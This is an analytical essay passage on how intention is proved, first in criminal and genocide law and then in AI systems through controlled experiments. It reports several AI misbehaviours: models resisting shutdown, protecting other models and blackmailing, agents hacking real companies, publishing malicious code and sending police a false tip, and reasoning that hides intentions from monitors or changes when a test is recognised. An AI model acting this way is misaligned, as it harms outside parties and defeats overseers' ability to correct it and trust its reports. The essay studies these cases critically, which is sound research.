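It is tempting to translate these standards into numbers. In a civil case, English and American courts ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, which sounds like a probability above 50%. For criminal cases, we can work out a threshold from the costs of the two possible mistakes. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when the probability of guilt, p, satisfies

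p × 1 > (1 − p) × 10

which means that p must be above 10/11, or about 91%. When the American judge Jack Weinstein asked his colleagues in 1978 what probability "beyond a reasonable doubt" stood for, their figures ran from 76% to 95%.

The International Court of Justice's "fully conclusive" standard is presumably similar. *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), also by Milanovic, describes it as practically indistinguishable from proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

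Courts have resisted asking juries to calculate probabilities. In *R v. Adams* (1996), a rape case that depended on a DNA match, the defence had a statistician teach the jury to use Bayes' rule. The Court of Appeal thought this made the jurors' task needlessly complex and that they should weigh evidence by common sense. Clark's trial, three years later, showed that jurors who rely on common sense can still be misled by a faulty statistic.

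Two hypothetical cases give better reasons for doubt. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The probability that a spectator picked at random did not pay is 50.1%, yet it seems wrong for the organisers to win a case against him on that basis. The problem is worse at higher probabilities. If 24 of the 25 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and no one can tell which one held back, the probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 96%, higher than Blackstone's threshold and every figure that Weinstein's colleagues gave. Most people would still refuse to convict any of them.

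One explanation, which David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher defended in 2012, is that the evidence would be the same if this particular prisoner were innocent. The will that Mundy made a few days before she drowned is different, because it would probably not exist if Smith had been planning nothing. This explanation seems right about the prisoners, but the distinction between the two kinds of evidence is not sharp, because any inference from conduct to intention relies on a generalisation about other people, such as that someone who fires a loaded gun at a person's head usually means harm.

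"The only reasonable inference" is even harder to turn into a number. Suppose a judge assigns these invented probabilities to four explanations of a military campaign: 88% that the army intended to destroy part of the group, whatever else it intended; 5% that it intended only to expel people; 4% that it intended only to punish them; and 3% that it was fighting insurgents. If she considers the other three explanations one at a time, she may dismiss each as too improbable to be reasonable. Together, however, they have a probability of 12%, which is more doubt than Blackstone's ratio allows. Another judge with the same probabilities may think a 5% chance is enough to make an explanation reasonable, and the two would then vote differently even though they agree about the evidence.

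"Reasonable" also cannot mean whatever a reasonable judge might conclude. Six experienced judges found other explanations of Myanmar's conduct reasonable, so under that definition the majority would have had to change its conclusion once it knew how they had voted.

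## Tests of intention in AI systems

Researchers can run an AI system many times from the same starting point and change one thing each time, whereas nobody can rerun a military campaign to see what the army would have done if the villagers had already left. Researchers can often also read the reasoning the system writes before it acts. But language models learned to write from human text, so a model can write as if it had an intention whether or not it has one.

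### Guaranteeing the outcome

In 2024, Ward and colleagues tested the behavioural version of their definition, in which an observer guarantees an outcome and sees whether the agent then acts differently. They started with other researchers' experiments on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. One program had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, it still ran to the far right, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. Another program had trained with coins in many different places. It stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was directly in front of it, so it passed the test. On an ordinary level, the two programs would have looked alike because both would have run right and reached the coin.

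The test doesn't show whether the program that ignored the coin was aiming for the end of the level or just had a habit of running right. A full test would also have to guarantee outcomes in combination, which Ward and colleagues say is impractical, so the coin could still have been one of several reasons for the program's behaviour.

An experimenter can guarantee an outcome for a language model by adding a sentence to the conversation. In one example, a user told OpenAI's GPT-4 that they might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

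They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, and stopped hinting if the user had already mentioned a banana, but not if the user had mentioned an apple. When the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", GPT-4 first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and moved on once it had succeeded, as we'd expect of an agent treating "monkey" as a means to "banana".

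In Ward and colleagues' last example, GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text *in order to* teach the user about explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the extra sentence may have revealed what the text was about, or may have led GPT-4 to give harmlessness more weight against helpfulness. Either way, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive. A better experiment would include a version that names the explosive without saying that the user can already make it. If GPT-4 refused that too, its refusal would not be evidence about whether it had meant to teach anyone.

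These were a few single conversations, but Aditya and Gerson later used the same basic method with many runs and many changes in *Why did my model do that?* They asked models to improve an email seeking investment for a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review revealing that its main client used the company's product for mass surveillance of an ethnic minority. The model Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 65% of runs, for example by adding a warning to the email. It never did so when the researchers replaced the surveillance material with something dull.

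Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%. Removing the legal worries or the risk to investors had a much smaller effect, and only removing several of these at once lowered the rate to about 3%. Moving the company to Sweden made no difference by itself, but lowered the rate from 18% to 13% once other reasons were gone. Removing one reason may therefore change little while others remain, a problem also posed by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example of a bomber who wanted two people dead.

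The recipient also mattered. Kimi K2.5 blew the whistle in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 23% when it was going to a regulator and 11% when it was going to landlords. Concern for the people under surveillance would not explain this, since a regulator could presumably do more for them than a board could. Aditya and Gerson conclude that the recipient's financial stake in the company also affected the model's behaviour. They warn, as the explosive example suggests, that it is often hard to know what a change to the prompt has really changed.

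### Not trying or not able

A system that does badly at a task may not be pursuing the goal, or it may be pursuing it without much skill. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. MacDermott and colleagues' measure had compared behaviour with chance, which gives skilful agents higher scores. Everitt and colleagues compare it with what the same agent could have achieved by using all its abilities:

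goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) / (result with full use of its abilities − result of random choices)

Suppose that a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, the model is good enough at measuring to reach 17 cm, and it actually builds 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly, and could reach only 16 cm at best, would score a full 1 for building 16 cm. (These figures are invented.)

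In the experiment, the models had three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and a measuring tool whose readings were typically off by about 10%, so it helped to measure each block several times. Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate a block's height, and used its errors to simulate how good a tower it should be able to build. In other tasks, the models had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while the program replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and interrupted them with passages from Wikipedia.

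The researchers tested eight models in the spring of 2025, all of which are now long out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the maximum score, and most of the others fell clearly short of it. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block more than once, but then measured each only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat, but not up to the level of its estimated ability.

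A model that scores low may still have intended to build a good tower. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also have trained their models to keep answers short and finish promptly. Someone who measures a shelf only once because he is in a hurry still intends to put it up. Persistence can also mislead an observer. Some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same measurement, which looks like diligence if we only count measurements. Everitt and colleagues admit that they can't distinguish habit from deliberate effort this way.

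### Why a model might resist being shut down

In 2025, researchers reported that some language models interfered with an instruction to shut down while they still had a task to finish. The models may have valued their own survival, or they may only have been trying to finish the task because nobody had made clear which instruction took priority.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* tested these explanations by rewriting the instructions. The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was working through maths problems when it received a message that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The team ran each version 1,000 times.

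| What the model was up against | Complied at once | Prediction if survival outweighs instructions | Prediction if it puts the task first unless told otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advance warning | 7% | Low | Low |
| A warning that it must allow a shutdown | 84% | Low | Unclear |
| An instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else | 100% | Low | High |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% | Very low | High |
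| A shutdown only after it has finished the task | 100% | Low | High |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks, because the team counted a run as compliant only if the model's next step was to request the next problem. Some of the model's non-compliant actions were like saving work first, which most people would do if they learned that their next click would switch off the computer.

The last three rows are strong evidence against a desire to survive that overrides clear instructions. If such a desire had overridden the instructions in 1% of runs, the chance of 1,000 compliant runs in a row would be about 1 in 23,000 (0.99 to the power of 1,000). OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs of each of these versions. But a mild preference for survival that always gives way to a clear instruction would produce the same results as no preference, and the team accepts that its results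 don't rule one out.

Other experiments gave less clear results. Palisade Research, which had reported the original behaviour, found that clearer instructions mostly reduced resistance but didn't end it. Grok 4's rate of resistance rose from 93% to 97%, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own set-up and found it less effective than the team's own wording. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials, reports that models were *less* likely to obey an instruction to allow shutdown if it came in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Ambiguity about which instruction takes priority doesn't obviously explain that result.

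A reader of the Google DeepMind post objected to the word "ambiguity". The reader thought the models had worked out that staying on would help them finish the task, and would work out the same thing about many other tasks, but gave explicit instructions more weight. One of the researchers replied that the results fit a narrower explanation, in which a model avoids shutdown only because shutdown would interrupt this particular job. The two largely agree that avoiding shutdown was a means to finishing the maths, and there is little sign that the model did it for its own sake. They disagree about how many other tasks would lead models to use the same means, which this experiment can't settle. That it was only a means isn't very reassuring, since Terror Bomber also kills the children only as a means.

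### The comparison with ape language

The shutdown dispute is part of a wider disagreement about evidence. Some researchers say that language models *scheme*, meaning they covertly and strategically pursue goals their developers did not want. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language.

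The ape sign-language experiments began with great excitement. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. But the researchers relied on striking anecdotes and did not work out how often apes would produce such combinations by chance. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was 16 signs begging repeatedly for an orange, and he may have learned only that signing more brought food sooner.

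Summerfield and colleagues find four similar faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, weak theory and exaggerated interpretation. A widely repeated story has GPT-4 hiring a worker on the TaskRabbit website and lying to him. In fact, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. In a study of cheating at chess, the researchers counted some merely unexpected moves as cheating, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. A bad move would look the same. (Summerfield and colleagues accept the study's main finding about o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.)

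They also suggest a control for the shutdown experiments. Researchers would tell a model to recommend one dessert and also tell it that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would see a threat to humanity, yet it would be wavering between conflicting instructions just as it did when one of them was to shut down. This is a good objection to inferring a special desire for survival, but a weaker objection to worrying about the behaviour, because a model that handles conflicting instructions badly can do more damage when it has access to a server than when it is recommending desserts.

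Critics also complain that researchers often tell models to achieve a goal "at all costs" and then express alarm when they do. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind team removed such language and found that scheming for self-preservation fell to almost nothing. But the same article describes experiments at Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which models protected *other* models from shutdown. Song, who led the team, said that its prompts did not stress the importance of any goal. If so, pressure from the prompt can't be the whole explanation, though the models may still have been playing a part that the scenario suggested.

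Defenders of the research can also answer that one well-documented case is enough to show what a model *can* do. Summerfield and colleagues would presumably agree, since they distinguish capability from propensity, and rates and controls are needed mainly for claims about propensity. They don't deny that models might scheme. Some later work has followed their recommendations. Aditya and Gerson, for example, replaced the surveillance file with a dull one, which is the sort of control that Terrace's colleagues lacked.

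### What records of real conduct show

It matters less that test scenarios are contrived if models also do surprising things outside them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude, the company's language model, acted on real websites in ways its developers did not want. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world effects.

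Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it used a police department's form to submit a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that the model's instructions prohibited several actions, such as creating accounts and making purchases, but not submitting forms.

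"Claude filled in a form" and "Claude gave the police false information" are both true descriptions of what it did. Filling in a form was clearly part of its task, but misleading the police played no part that we can see, because nothing else Claude did depended on anyone believing the tip. It would probably have entered an equally fictitious comment in a form on a recipe site. Researchers could check this by running the same task on harmless copies of many different pages. If Claude invented details everywhere, the police tip would be poor evidence of any aim concerning the police. The tip would still be worrying, like the case of the hired man at the pump, because the falsehood didn't stop Claude.

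Cases where Claude got around a restriction are more informative about its aims. Bratman's account predicts that an agent who intends a result will look for another way to achieve it when something blocks the first. If a tool blocks a request for a page and the model finds a different route to the same page, its behaviour is probably organised around getting the page. This doesn't show that it aimed to break a rule, because the route is its means of getting the page, and the fact that someone had forbidden that route doesn't help it do so.

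More serious incidents show how much a model's intentions depend on what it believes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four security tests in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the real internet. A model that believes its target is fake resembles the man who doesn't know that the water is poisoned. *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals* quotes Anthropic's statement in July that it had seen no evidence of "a model pursuing a goal of its own". By September, however, Anthropic had identified two recurring problems: "biased reasoning", in which models dismissed or misread signs that they were on the real internet, and "recklessness" in the pursuit of a task.

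TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't perfectly aligned* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that a system was probably real, while an internal research model stopped once it concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise. This is close to a natural experiment, since the two models learned similar things and only one stopped. Opus 4.7's decision to continue can't have depended on believing that it was in a simulation. This doesn't show that it wanted to harm a real company, because Strategic Bomber also carries on when he knows about the school.

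### Written reasoning as testimony

Records of these incidents include what the models wrote to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic follows OpenAI in admitting its Claude models reached out*, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then argued that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the date was 2026, and published the package. The date was not evidence of a simulation, because it would have been the same on the real internet.

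We can't tell from this passage alone whether Mythos 5 made an honest mistake or was making an excuse. A model trained mostly on older text might genuinely find the date odd. One test would be to show it the same date when believing it was in a simulation would give it a reason to *stop*. It should reach the same conclusion about the date if the mistake was honest, but not if it was an excuse.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced its answer. Summerfield and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave models a hint about the right answer to a question. The models often switched to the hinted answer, but mentioned the hint in their reasoning in only 20–30% of those cases. Suppose a model mentions a hint with probability 0.25 if it used the hint, and with probability 0.01 if it did not (the second figure is invented). A mention then multiplies the odds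 that it used the hint by 25. The absence of a mention multiplies them by only about 0.76, so finding nothing suspicious in the reasoning should reassure us very little.

Training can make a model's silence about its intentions even less informative. Summerfield and colleagues also cite work in which developers monitored a model's reasoning to prevent cheating, and the model seems to have learned to keep its intentions out of what it wrote.

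The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that affected its behaviour. Kimi K2.5 endorsed many motives at once for its whistleblowing. Ethics was not the one it cited most often, but removing the ethical content changed its behaviour more than any other single change. Aditya and Gerson therefore treat written reasoning as a source of hypotheses, which they check by changing the circumstances. The Google DeepMind team likewise saw in Gemini's reasoning a concern about losing its progress on the maths, and rewrote the instructions to test whether that concern affected its behaviour. In a third of the non-compliant runs without a warning, Gemini also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so some of its "resistance" may have been an attempt to play along.

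Researchers might avoid relying on a model's testimony altogether by measuring its internal activity. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which combines behavioural and internal evidence, argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of good aims as systems become more capable, because behaving well is useful for many other aims. This is a strong reason to look inside a model, but finding that its internal activity encodes a goal isn't enough to show that the goal guides its actions. An actor can remember Macbeth's ambitions without sharing them. Researchers would have to alter the internal signal and see whether the behaviour changed, and they would face the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised about knowing what an internal variable stands for.

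A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In a British government evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models could tell that they were in a test. Both explanations predict good behaviour in any test that a model recognises, so more such tests would not help decide between them.

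Varying how obvious it is to a model that it is being observed could help test its intentions. *Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes such an experiment. Investigators would tell the model that OpenAI's staff were watching closely, and see whether it attacked less often. If it did, that would suggest that it had known what they wanted but had not cared enough to comply when nobody seemed to be watching.

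### Having intentions and being usefully described as having them

Ward and colleagues argue that it is reasonable to attribute intentions to GPT-4 because it adapts its behaviour sensibly to a wide range of changes. Their definition of intention depends only on behaviour, so applying it doesn't require settling what, if anything, GPT-4 is conscious of. Some developers now also attribute intentions to models with little qualification. In one set of case studies, Anthropic describes a model that "pursues its own motivation" against a user's instructions.

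Summerfield and colleagues think such language often goes beyond the evidence. They compare a language model, which can take on many roles, to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to break anybody's knees. Anthropic's explanation of an earlier experiment, in which Claude resorted to blackmail, partly supports the comparison. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that the company traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. But the origin of a behaviour doesn't settle its purpose, since a man who robs a bank the way he saw it done in films still intends to rob it.

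*Stated values, revealed habits* proposes treating models' behavioural tendencies as habits rather than as preferences or values. This is useful because it predicts that a habit should persist after its result has become worthless. The CoinRun program that ran past its coin fits this description fairly well. GPT-4 in the banana game does not, because it stopped hinting as soon as hints were no longer useful, although a person had only just given it the goal that the hints served.

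Even researchers who doubt that models have minds may need the distinction between means and ends. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* asks whether models that try to please whoever is grading them do so for its own sake or to achieve something else later. It judges that current models mostly do it for its own sake. The difference matters to a developer because a model that pleases the grader only as a means may change its opinion of the grader during further training while keeping its underlying aim.

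Dennett would accept that a model has intentions if describing it that way predicts its behaviour better than any simpler description does. A follower of Davidson would also ask what caused the behaviour. Both could test whether a model's apparent aim belongs only to a role it is playing, as an actor's might, by changing the role while keeping the opportunity to pursue the aim. If the aim belongs only to the role, it should disappear. It would be much harder to attribute to the role if it appeared, unprompted, whether the model was playing an accountant, a tutor or a gangster.
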